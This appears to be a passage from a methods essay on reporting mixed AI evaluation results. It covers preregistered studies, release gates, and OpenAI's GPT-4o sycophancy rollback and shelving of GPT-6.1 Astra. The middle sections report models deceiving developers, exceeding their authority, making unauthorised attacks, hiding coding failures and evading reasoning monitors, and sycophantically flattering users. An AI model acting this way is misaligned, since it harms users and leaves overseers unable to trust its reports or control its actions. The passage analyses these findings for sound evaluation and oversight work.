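Zhu and Zhang tested their judge on sets of ten solutions, one correct and nine with errors of known size. It ranked the correct solution above a flawed one in 76% to 99% of comparisons, depending on the size of the error. But within most types of error, it detected larger mistakes no more easily than smaller ones. The judge could therefore help separate right solutions from wrong ones, but it is unsuitable for measuring how wrong a solution is.

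By these criteria, the original study had both an unstable instrument and an unreachable gate. Its negative result about the instrument is sound, but it provides no evidence on whether language models can judge partial solutions, because the team never got to test that.

### A ledger of every gate

A study with several gates can list each one with its threshold, result and verdict. Yuan and Yuan did this for their study of multiple-choice questions, where three of the eight gates passed. Readers can then check that no failed gate was left out and that the paper applies the thresholds it set.

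The study narrowly failed its gate on overall accuracy. The deciding test gave a p-value of 0.027, and passing required a value below 0.01. A team that had not committed to this threshold could have used the usual 0.05 and reported a significant improvement.

The gates were not equally hard to pass, so the count of three out of eight is less informative than the details. For one gate, Yuan and Yuan predicted which of two methods would do better. All 13 of their predictions were right, but they made no prediction for the other 71 comparisons, and a simple rule of thumb was right in all 14 cases it covered. For another gate, they predicted the number of answer options at which the usual method would start to do worse than an alternative. The prediction was close enough for five of the seven models, exactly the number required, but guessing "eight options" every time would have worked for six.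 They report both baseline results themselves. A ledger should include a simple baseline for each prediction where possible, so that readers can see how hard each gate was to pass.

Failures recorded in the ledger do not always reach the abstract. Yuan and Yuan give the count in their introduction, but their abstract mentions none of the five failed gates. Yuan and Zhao (2026) were more open in the abstract of *Searching for Plans You Can Actually Build*. Their software plans how to spread the training of a large model across many processors, and they required its plan to run at least 98% as fast as the best hand-made one. On one type of hardware, it reached 93.4%. They give this figure in the abstract and label it a "FAIL", and they also report two results that were more favourable.

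### Claims written before the results

Xun went further and wrote the conclusion for each possible outcome in advance. The paper then had to use the sentence that matched the results, so readers can check whether Xun softened a disappointing conclusion or exaggerated a good one. Under the plan, a further experiment would also be cancelled if the second one failed. Xun followed this rule, which prevented a search through variations until one worked.

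Writing a claim in advance prevents hindsight from influencing it, but the claim can still be broader than the evidence supports. The sentence written for the second experiment's outcome describes a whole family of adjustments as "bounded", meaning that none of them could work at that place in the model. Xun had tried only two strengths of one kind of adjustment, plus a fixed version for comparison, and the result was still improving at the higher strength. The data support only the conclusion that these adjustments did not reach the threshold at the strengths tested.

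### A list of predictions and misses

In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) studied verifiers, models that check whether another model's output meets a requirement. Developers may retrain a verifier on the other model's latest outputs. As that model improves, it breaks the requirement less often, so the new training data contains few failures and the verifier can lose its ability to recognise them. The team registered six predictions for its main experiment, and five came true.

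The failed prediction concerned the score that developers would use to monitor the verifier. The team expected retraining to raise this score by at least 0.05 for two types of verifier attached to one of the models, but the changes were +0.042 and −0.012. An earlier pilot had informed three of the six predictions, including this one. The three predictions made without the pilot all came true, which is more impressive than the overall count suggests.

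An appendix also lists the predictions for other experiments, including misses as small as 0.002. Some results missed their predictions because they were better than expected. Readers can use such a list to judge whether a theory predicts the size of an effect or only its direction, which a pass-or-fail record may not show.

Cieślak and Łubiński's interpretation of their failed prediction is less convincing. They call the failure "informative rather than cosmetic" and argue that it strengthens their case, because the score did not reliably recover and so is a poor guide for developers. But if the score had risen as predicted, it would have risen while the verifier was getting worse, so it would still have been a poor guide. A prediction tests little if both outcomes support the same conclusion. The team might have noticed this if it had written down in advance what it would conclude from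 each outcome, as Xun did.

### How readers can check the date

All of these formats work only if the plan predates the data. The teams recorded hashes of their plans, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Changing the file changes the code, so a matching hash is evidence that the plan is the original. But it does not prove when the team wrote the plan, as Yuan and Yuan acknowledge about their own records, because a team could write the plan after seeing the data and then calculate the hash. An independent registry solves this by recording the date when a team deposits the plan or its hash.

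Deviations from the plan also need dates. Zhu and Zhang disclose that they froze part of the plan for their second campaign after seeing two early results. They therefore don't describe the whole campaign as preregistered, although they fixed the 99% gate before the test it applied to.

### Exploratory work

Many researchers object that preregistration is a poor fit for exploratory work. At the start of a project, they often don't know which measure is useful, how noisy it is, or how large an effect to expect. A plan fixed too early may force them to test the wrong thing or ignore something interesting. Preregistration also takes time, and in AI the model under study may be obsolete before the work is finished.

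Zhu and Zhang's experience supports the objection, because they fixed two thresholds before they knew enough to choose them. But the objection is about when to preregister. Researchers can explore first, label those results as exploratory, and then preregister a test of the most promising ones on new data. Yuan and Yuan worked this way and never used their exploratory pilot as confirmation. If a project stops at the exploratory stage, the paper can still be valuable as long as it claims no more than exploratory results support.

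Readers learn little from a label such as "exploratory" unless the team also states when it thought of the analysis, which results it had already seen, and how many alternatives it tried. Cieślak and Łubiński cover the first two points for their follow-up experiments in a table that lists whether a written plan existed and what the team knew when it made the plan. For one experiment on a larger model, the entry for the plan is "none". They also state that they chose the categories for a separate experiment on emotions in text after seeing earlier results.

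Labels matter because explanations formed after the fact often sound convincing. Zhu and Zhang at first called their judge's changing rankings "overnight drift" because the second set of requests had gone out a day later. This was a reasonable guess, but they tested it with a preregistered two-day comparison, in which a difference of less than 3 percentage points between same-day and next-day agreement would count against the idea. The difference was half a point, so they dropped the name.

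## GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra: reporting mixed evidence at a release gate

A release gate determines whether the public gets a model at all, whereas a research team whose study fails its own gate has to change what it claims. The company that sets a release gate usually also runs the tests and earns money if the model passes. OpenAI has publicly explained two release decisions. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after mostly good results, and withdrew it within days. In September 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

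### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked model updates at the time. Automated "offline" evaluations covered maths, coding and chat. Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it felt to use. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also measured deception and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), mainly to track progress. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of people on the old one.

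The results for the April update were split.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | "Generally looked good" |
| A/B test | The users who tried the update seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | The release process did not include one |

OpenAI chose the favourable measurements over what it called "the subjective flags of the expert testers" and finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. A week after the release, it described its decision to go ahead as "the wrong call".

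### Why the favourable results were weak evidence

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One was a new reward signal for reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Like the training, the A/B test used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. OpenAI had therefore trained the model to win users' approval and then tested whether users approved of it. A sycophantic model would probably pass such a test, so the good result was almost no evidence against sycophancy. The offline evaluations did not cover sycophancy either. Of the three results in the table, only the testers' unease had much to do with sycophancy, and the other two were favorable.

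Researchers can avoid this mistake by asking whether each favourable result would have looked different if the feared problem were present. A result that would have looked the same doesn't offset a warning from another source, however large the sample.

### What to do with a vague warning

OpenAI's mistake is easier to see in hindsight. Suppose 20 people test every update, and each has a 5% chance of feeling uneasy about a harmless one. If they judge independently, a company that let any objection stop a release would block 64% of harmless updates. Requiring three objections would block only 7.5% of them, but the company might miss a fault that only one or two people noticed.

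A better rule is to run a measurement whenever testers object. For example, the company could write 200 questions in which the user holds a mistaken belief, then count how often the old and new versions go along with it. That might not have been enough in April 2025, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI could have measured the wrong thing.

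The weight that testers' warnings deserve also depends on how reliable such warnings usually are. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If testers had felt uneasy about all five and four had turned out fine, their doubts about the April update would deserve less weight than if they had objected only to that one. OpenAI's account omits this history, the number of testers who objected, and all figures from the A/B test. Companies have more reason to publish a detailed account after a public failure than after a near miss, so outsiders see a biased sample of these decisions.

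OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a release. It would act on proxy measurements or testers' judgements even when A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early test phase for volunteers. Because the April release notes contained too little information, OpenAI said it would include known limitations in announcements of even small updates. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI did not say how strong a tester's objection would have to be to stop a release.

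### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model fell short of the bar for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting the actions it had taken.

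OpenAI presumably planned the release because the new model was better at something, so the full results were probably mixed, but this time OpenAI gave more weight to the unfavourable ones. In 2025 it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress, whereas in 2026 deception helped to stop a flagship release. That is good evidence that the promise to treat such behaviour as a blocking concern had some effect.

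How badly the model failed is much less clear. "Didn't quite" suggests a narrow miss, but "high levels of deception" suggests a wide one. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) covers the same findings but gives no score or threshold.

The accounts also don't specify whether the bar was a fixed limit or a requirement that the new model be no worse than the last one. The same model can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the fixed limit is 3% deceptive reports. If the old model's rate is 1% and the new one's is 2.5%, the new model passes the fixed limit but fails the comparison. If the rates are 6% and 4%, the results are reversed. Comparing each model with the last also allows a slow decline if the company tolerates small losses. With a margin of 1 percentage point, five releases in a row could each pass while the rate of deception rose by almost 5 points.

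### The predecessor as a yardstick

The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had come out at the start of September. OpenAI called it "our most aligned model" on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, and gave results from a new test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the finished product, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

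If OpenAI used the same test for GPT-6.1, the new model could only match that score or do worse. A single violation would make it "worse than its predecessor", so the size of the test matters. With 100 attempts per model and no violations by the predecessor, GPT-6.1 would need at least six violations for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in an exact two-sided test. Zero violations in 100 attempts would also be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3% for GPT-6 Astra.

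But on the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, published results from testing GPT-6 Astra in simulated settings. Jackson reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive developers and planted malicious code in open-source projects. The model often appeared to know that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had stated were real.

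Both results can be correct because the tests used different tasks, and together they show that GPT-6 Astra's tendency to exceed its authority varied between tests. If OpenAI's gate compared GPT-6.1 with GPT-6 Astra on one or two tests, a pass would have meant only that GPT-6.1 did no worse on those tests than a predecessor whose own record was disputed.

OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra was more mixed than the launch page's headline claim. OpenAI reported fewer destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work, and better resistance to prompt injection (attempts to hijack a model with hidden text). But it expressed concern about monitorability, which is how well people can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning.

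Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI had also altered several benchmark results for GPT-6 Astra since first posting the launch announcement on 3 September. Corrections are normal, but anyone who uses a predecessor's score as a threshold needs to know which version of the score applies.

### What the November documents added

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with a system card, which describes the model's safety tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card's highlights, which include several unfavourable results. The new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested, which can make a good score less reliable. In some tests it was better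 at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had also seen resistance to jailbreaks get worse, and had adjusted what the model would refuse.

OpenAI deserves credit for putting these findings at the front of the document. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a change log, which is a good remedy for the problem Forlini found. It includes a section titled "Blocker Deception", apparently about the concealed obstacles.

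The finding on obstacles raises the question of whether OpenAI applied the gate consistently. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, which had done worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting its actions, but released GPT-6.2, which was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting part of its work. The two decisions could be consistent if GPT-6.2 was much better than GPT-6.1, or if the findings came from different tests. To judge this, readers need all three models' scores on the same test, along with the threshold.

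Coverage of GPT-6.2 shows why the scores themselves matter. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a report that OpenAI's tests found the model "twice as likely" to hide coding failures, and notes that the headline does not name the model it was compared with. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 30% to 60% are both a doubling. If the rates of concealment were 4% for GPT-6, 15% for GPT-6.1 and 8% for GPT-6.2, GPT-6.2 would be twice as likely as GPT-6 to hide failures, but a 10% gate would still justify both of OpenAI's decisions. With a 5% gate, releasing GPT-6.2 would have required an exception.

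The day after the system card came out, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers a model's development in three stages: research, use inside the company and release to the public. Alignment tests come at the second stage, before most employees' work depends on the model or customers can use it. OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. According to a 2026 news report in 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, OpenAI trains models without internet access, halts the work automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An outsider could test the 35-second limit, and a limit on deception could be just as specific.

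### What a reader needs to judge a gate

Six pieces of information would let someone outside the company assess a release decision. The last column lists what Jackson's article provides on each.

| Information | What readers can check with it | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Whether the model missed narrowly or by a wide margin | No figure |
| Date of the threshold | Whether the company moved it after seeing results | No date |
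| Score, with uncertainty | Whether luck could explain the verdict | "Poorly", and worse than previous models |
| Exact version tested | Whether the results apply to the released model | Named |
| Who may override the result | Whether a failure actually stops a release | The company, apparently acting alone |
| Changes before a retest | Whether a later pass reflects a better model | Same base model, with further work on the failings |

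Ray's article on the cancelled model describes "the Astra model" as state of the art in several kinds of work. The wording closely matches the launch page of GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, so a reader could easily credit the cancelled model with its predecessor's results.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out public rules on overrides for one group of risks, capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping people make biological weapons. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership may approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The framework also requires OpenAI to judge that risks are "sufficiently minimized", which leaves more room for interpretation than a number would. Leaders should have some power to overrule a test, because a faulty test can fail a sound model. But if they can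 do so privately, readers cannot distinguish a model that passed from one that failed and got an exception. Publishing each override with its reason would solve this.

### Retesting after a failure

A developer whose model fails a gate will normally change the model and test it again. This is what a gate is for, but each new test also gives an inadequate model another chance to pass by luck.

Suppose a company wants a model to give deceptive reports on at most 5% of tasks. It tests 200 tasks and passes any model with 10 or fewer deceptive reports. A model with a true rate of 8% should fail, and usually does: its chance of passing one test is 6.9%. Now suppose the company keeps making changes that have no effect, and tests each new version on 200 fresh tasks. If q is the chance of passing a single test, the chance of passing at least once in k attempts is

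P(at least one pass) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

| Attempts | Chance that the 8% model passes at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 10 | 51% |

After ten attempts, the inadequate model is slightly more likely than not to have passed. If it has, a company that publishes only the last result will accurately report a score below its threshold.

The company can correct for this by deciding at the start how many attempts it will allow and making each test stricter. If it allows five attempts and at most 7 deceptive reports per test instead of 10, the 8% model has only a 4% chance of passing any of them. A good model with a true rate of 2% would still pass a single test 95% of the time.

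A stricter threshold does not help if developers train the model on the tasks it failed. The model may then learn to report honestly on those tasks and continue to deceive on others, so a retest needs tasks that nobody used to repair the model. The developers should also say what they changed, because a real improvement is plausible if they used a new training method aimed at deception, but not if they only changed the random seed.

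A release note can cover the whole history briefly:

> We allowed up to five tests of 200 new tasks, with a limit of 7 deceptive reports per test. The first version had 17 and the second had 12. We then removed a reward that had favoured claims of success, and the third version had 5 (2.5%; 95% interval: 0.8% to 5.7%).

The interval extends slightly above 5%, so even this pass does not prove that the model meets the company's standard. A larger final test would give a more precise estimate.

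There is no public evidence that GPT-6.2 passed by luck. But Jackson reports that OpenAI had said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as GPT-6.1, so knowing how many versions OpenAI tested between September and November would help readers interpret the result.

### Results with and without safeguards

A released product consists of a model and the safeguards around it, such as filters and monitors. Suppose two companies each report that their product complies with 2% of dangerous requests. With the safeguards off, the first company's model complies with 40% and the second company's with 5%. The first company relies much more on its safeguards than the second does. If an attacker gets past them, its model is eight times as likely to comply as the second company's.

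Reports should therefore give results both with and without safeguards. The result without safeguards describes the model itself, and matters most where the safeguards may be missing, for example if someone steals the model's files. The result with safeguards describes what ordinary customers can do. The difference between the two shows how much effect the safeguards have.

OpenAI's comparison on authorised scope is ambiguous. In the sentence on its launch page, OpenAI described the 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol as "without production safeguards" but did not specify whether the 0% for GPT-6 Astra was too. If it was, the improvement came from the model. If OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards, they could account for some or all of the improvement. OpenAI could resolve the ambiguity by reporting results for both models with and without safeguards.

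### Reporting standards and outside review

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for such reports in *STREAM*, which covers evaluations of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemical and biological risks. Under the standard, developers explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results informed their decisions, and a three-page template helps them do so. The alignment tests that GPT-6.1 failed are outside that initial scope, but the same questions apply to them.

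A complete report can still rest on weak evidence, so somebody independent has to assess the reasoning. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

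METR agreed with Anthropic but found the report inadequate, and a headline that gave only one of these findings would be accurate but misleading. The reason for the agreement also affects the next release. If alignment training makes a model safe, a more capable model with the same training may be safe too. But the conclusion would not hold for a new model if the current one is safe because it lacks certain abilities that the new one has.

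### What companies may reasonably withhold

Publishing exact test questions or a detailed description of a monitoring system could help attackers. Future models might also learn the answers to published questions, and competitors can judge a company's progress from the scores of an unreleased model.

A company can still publish its limit on deceptive reports, the date it set the limit and the number of attempts. Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold a cancelled model's scores, but that reason weakens once a successor is on sale.

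When material has to stay private, a company can let an independent reviewer read it and publish a verdict. The reviewer can say whether the hidden material makes the case weaker or stronger without disclosing what it contains. METR, for example, saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, and thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewer needs to be free to publish an unfavourable verdict, because a company that could veto one could keep negative results unpublished.

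Jackson thinks voluntary openness is not enough. He thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision on GPT-6.1, but argues that no private company should make that decision. Users responded to the cancellation by threatening to switch to Anthropic, and competitors could gain by releasing models that a more careful company would hold back. He wants regulation under which governments assess models before release. A government assessor could still set a poor threshold or use a weak test, so the same six pieces of information would need to be public under that system.

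A release gate also comes too late for some risks, because a company can use a model internally before releasing it. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI aspires for this documentation to amount to a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. A safety case has to address the evidence against it as well as for it, so a developer who followed the proposal would have to account for a mixed result while there was still time to change the training.

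## The cases compared, and a split result written up in full

In all seven cases, someone who read only the headline would have believed more than the evidence supported. For each case, the table lists that belief, the conflicting results, and what people learned later.

| Case | What conflicted | What the public could read | What the headline suggested | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
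| Compressed models and Anthropic's classifiers | Averages barely moved, but many single outcomes changed; misuse fell, but refusals rose | Averages without margins; for the classifiers, the 0.38-point rise and the sample size | Compression costs nothing, and the safeguard adds no refusals | Compressed models typically disagree with their originals on 12% of items; Anthropic later wrote that refusals had helped to limit the safeguard's use |
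| AlpacaEval | Win rates against the quality of the answers | Raw win rates, later with a correction for length | The model with the highest win rate answers best | One fixed, uninformative text reached 86.5% |
| Llama 4 | An experimental version's score against the released version's | One score, with the word "experimental", and nothing about 27 private versions | The model people could download ranked second | It ranked 32nd |
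| Sparse autoencoders | Worse detection of harmful requests, but help in finding flaws in the data | The prediction, the result, the retraining and the caveats | The method does not work | No consistent gain on 113 other tasks; better steering with better-chosen features, though still below prompting |
| Anti-scheming training | Covert actions fell about 30-fold, but awareness of tests rose | Both findings, with the figures split between two announcements | The models had almost stopped deceiving people | Newer models mention tests far more often; how much awareness explains is still open |
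| Preregistered studies | The software ran as planned, but the studies failed their own gates | Every gate and result, though one abstract left out five failures | Language models cannot judge partial solutions | Models from four companies were similarly unstable, and no such judge could have met the gates |
| GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra | Users' approval against testers' unease; probably, better skills against worse alignment results | An account without figures after GPT-4o's withdrawal; a verdict without a score for GPT-6.1 | A routine improvement; a narrow miss | GPT-4o was plainly sycophantic within two days; the size of GPT-6.1's miss is still unclear |

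### Omission, weak measurement and honest disagreement

Some of these problems are omissions, where someone has a result that readers haven't seen. Llama 4 is the clearest example, because Meta already had the scores of its private versions. Singh and colleagues found another omission on the same site, the Arena, which had silently retired 205 of its 243 public models but had only 47 names on its official list of retired models. They argue that such removals make the remaining ratings less reliable. GPT-6.1 Astra is another example, because OpenAI must have the scores from the two evaluations that Kanchwala reported. Omissions can be fixed by publishing the existing results, without any new experiments.

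Disclosure does not help when nobody has the result. If OpenAI had published every figure from its A/B test of the GPT-4o update, readers would have seen more evidence that users liked the model but still nothing about sycophancy. Zhu and Zhang published their failure in detail, but their original question is as open as before. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), which tested six small and medium-sized models, found that compression can make a model less safe while leaving its quality scores intact. A developer who runs only quality tests can miss that change and so have no safety result to disclose. Weak measurement requires a better test or, until somebody runs one, a narrower claim.

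People can also share all the data and still disagree. In the dispute over sparse autoencoders, Marks guessed that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability lies in discovering problems nobody anticipated, and he suspected that the Google DeepMind team put nearly all of it there. He valued the method more for cases where researchers know what they want to remove from a model's reasoning but cannot collect data that isolates it. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise in practice if researchers tried hard to collect the data. More scores from the original experiment could not settle this. The two sides would need a test for which they predict different results, such as Marks's proposal to have a person remove irrelevant features by hand.

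People can easily apply the wrong remedy. A company that calls an omission a difference of interpretation avoids publishing what it left out, and critics who treat every weak measurement as concealment will demand files that do not exist. Many cases also involve more than one problem. For example, OpenAI and Apollo disclosed that evaluation awareness rose after anti-scheming training, but some press accounts omitted the rise. The remaining uncertainty about its effect is a measurement problem.

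### An invented study

The following study is invented. A team gives a chat model extra safety training and compares it with the original model. Before testing, the team deposits a plan with an independent registry:

- The primary outcome is harmful compliance on benchmark A, which has 1,000 plainly worded harmful requests.
- A secondary outcome is harmful compliance on benchmark B, which has 500 harmful requests disguised as fiction or homework. Any claim that the two models perform the same needs an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points.
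- A judge scores both models' answers to 400 ordinary requests from 0 to 10. The measure of helpfulness is the mean change in score, with the win rate as supporting information.
- The trained model may refuse at most 5% of 500 harmless requests. If it refuses more, the team will not recommend it for release.

Both models answer the same requests, so the team can sort the items by what happened to each.

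| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Complied before and after training | 50 | 23 |
| Complied before, safe after (fixed) | 70 | 22 |
| Safe before, complied after (newly broken) | 20 | 20 |
| Safe before and after | 860 | 435 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 |

**Benchmark A.** Compliance fell from 120 items to 70, or from 12.0% to 7.0%. With f items fixed, b newly broken and n in total, the change and its standard error are

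Δ = (b − f)/n = (20 − 70)/1,000 = −0.050

SE = √[((f + b)/n − Δ²)/n] = √[(0.090 − 0.0025)/1,000] = 0.00935

The 95% interval is −5.0 ± 1.96 × 0.935, or −6.8 to −3.2 points. The exact McNemar test, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses for proportions measured on the same items, supports this. It gives the probability that 90 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 70 to 20, which is about one in nine million.

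**Benchmark B.** Compliance went from 45 items to 43, or from 9.0% to 8.6%. The same formulas give a change of −0.4 points with a standard error of 1.30, so the 90% interval is −2.5 to +1.7. The lower end lies beyond −2, so the test does not show parity. With a disagreement rate of 42/500, or 0.084, the sample-size formula that Singh uses gives

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √0.084 / 0.02)² ≈ 1,300

This is a lower bound. An 80% chance of passing both one-sided tests would take about 1,800 items. If the true change were −0.4 points, even the original formula would give about 2,000.

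The plan did not include a non-inferiority test, though the team may be tempted to add one because the interval misses the margin on the favourable side. Its upper end, +1.7, is below +2, so a non-inferiority test with a 5% risk would have supported the claim that training did not raise compliance on B by 2 points or more. But that result depends on the level chosen. Krishnamachari recommends a 95% interval for both equivalence and non-inferiority claims, and that interval, −2.9 to +2.1, supports neither.

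The team has to compare the two changes directly to tell whether the method works less well on B. B has half as many items, so it could give a null result where A gives a significant one even if the method worked equally well on both. The changes differ by 4.6 points, with a standard error of √(0.935² + 1.296²), or 1.60, so the 95% interval for the difference is 1.5 to 7.7 points, and the method did help less on B. The reason may be that training broke 4.4% of the safe answers on B and only 2.3% of those on A, while fixing about half the failures on both (58% on A and 49% on B). With 20 broken answers on each benchmark, though, the difference in how often training broke safe answers could be chance.

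**Helpfulness.** The trained model won 220 of the 400 comparisons by an average of 0.5 points and lost 180 by an average of 0.9. Its win rate is 55%, but its mean change is

(220 × 0.5 − 180 × 0.9)/400 = (110 − 162)/400 = −0.13

The 95% interval for the win rate is 50.1% to 59.8%. An exact test against 50% gives a p-value of 0.051, so even the favourable summary is borderline. For the mean of the 400 differences, a standard deviation of 0.9 gives a standard error of 0.9/√400, or 0.045. The 95% interval is then −0.22 to −0.04, so the trained model is slightly less helpful by the planned measure.

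**Harmless requests.** The trained model refused 31 of 500, or 6.2%. For a small proportion p, the Wilson interval is more reliable than the simple formula:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.062, n = 500 and z = 1.96, this gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 8.7%. The model failed the gate because it refused 31 times and the gate allowed 25 refusals.

The interval includes 5%, but the team should still report a failed gate, because that was its rule, and add that the true rate may be on either side of 5%. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) avoids arguments about whether a method really failed by testing its own 5% limit in both directions, once for evidence that a method exceeds the limit and once for evidence that it stays below. The invented result would satisfy neither test. If the true refusal rate were exactly 5%,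 31 or more refusals would occur about 13% of the time, so the data do not show that the rate is above 5%. The one-sided upper limit is 8.3%, so the data do not show that the rate is below 5% either. Showing that would have required 16 or fewer refusals.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a real safety study, reports results at this level of detail. It examined how safety scores change when developers put a model inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it work in several steps. It used 90% intervals and an equivalence margin of 2 points, which it justified as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. Only 4 of 12 comparisons showed equivalence. On a test of social bias, one scaffold changed the score by −0.21 points (−0.72 to +0.31), while another changed it by −7.55. The paper reports whether each main comparison was significant and whether it was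 equivalent, and one was both. It also gives results for margins of 1, 3 and 5 points. The invented result on benchmark B would not show equivalence at 1 or 2 points, but would at 3.

### Two abstracts from the same data

Singh's paper on compression prints one evaluation twice, first as researchers usually report it and then in full, without a single new measurement. The invented study allows the same comparison. A selective abstract might read:

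> We introduce a safety training method that cuts harmful compliance by 42%. On benchmark A, compliance falls from 12.0% to 7.0% (p < 0.001), and the method corrects 70 unsafe answers. On benchmark B, the trained model performs on par with the original, with no significant difference. The method does not make the model less useful. In 400 head-to-head comparisons, a judge preferred the trained model's answers 55% of the time, and the trained model refused only 6.2% of harmless requests. Our results show that simple training can make AI systems substantially safer while keeping them helpful.

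Every number in the abstract is correct. The 42% is the 5-point fall divided by the original 12. But the abstract gives the 70 fixed answers without the 20 newly broken ones, and the win rate without the lower mean score. "On par" presents the result of a test that was too small as a finding of equal performance. The abstract uses "low" instead of mentioning the gate, so readers can't tell that the model failed it. The last sentence extends the result from one model to "AI systems".

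A complete abstract takes about the same space, roughly 100 words:

> We tested a safety training method on one chat model. On benchmark A, our primary outcome, harmful compliance fell from 12.0% to 7.0% (95% interval for the change: −6.8 to −3.2 points). On benchmark B, it went from 9.0% to 8.6% (90% interval: −2.5 to +1.7), which does not establish that the method helped or that the two rates are within 2 points of each other. A judge preferred the trained model's answers in 55% of 400 comparisons but scored them 0.13 points lower on average. The trained model refused 6.2% of harmless requests, above our preset limit of 5%, so we do not recommend releasing it in this form.

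Cutting the claims about usefulness and about AI in general made room for this. The method still looks promising, and a reader who wants to improve it now knows to start with disguised requests and excessive refusals.

A real abstract would also name the model, its version and its settings. Gringras and Salahshoor checked abstracts about reasoning models, which can work through a problem before they answer, and found that only 2.2% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. They describe how a test of one cheap model with reasoning off could become a newspaper report that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", even if everyone along the way repeated their source fairly.

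### The results table and the limitations

The paper's main table should list every outcome in the plan, in the plan's order, with its verdict.

| Outcome | Original | Trained | Change | Interval | Verdict under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, A (primary; 1,000 items) | 12.0% | 7.0% | −5.0 points | 95%: −6.8 to −3.2 | Benefit shown |
| Harmful compliance, B (500 items) | 9.0% | 8.6% | −0.4 points | 90%: −2.5 to +1.7 | Neither benefit nor parity shown |
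| Mean helpfulness score (400 requests) | – | – | −0.13 points | 95%: −0.22 to −0.04 | Slightly worse |
| Win rate (same 400 requests) | – | 55% | – | 95%: 50.1% to 59.8% | Supporting information |
| Refusals of harmless requests (500) | Not measured | 6.2% | – | 95%: 4.4% to 8.7% | Failed the 5% gate |

The counts of fixed and newly broken items can go directly below it. The limitations paragraph should then explain what each gap prevents the team from claiming:

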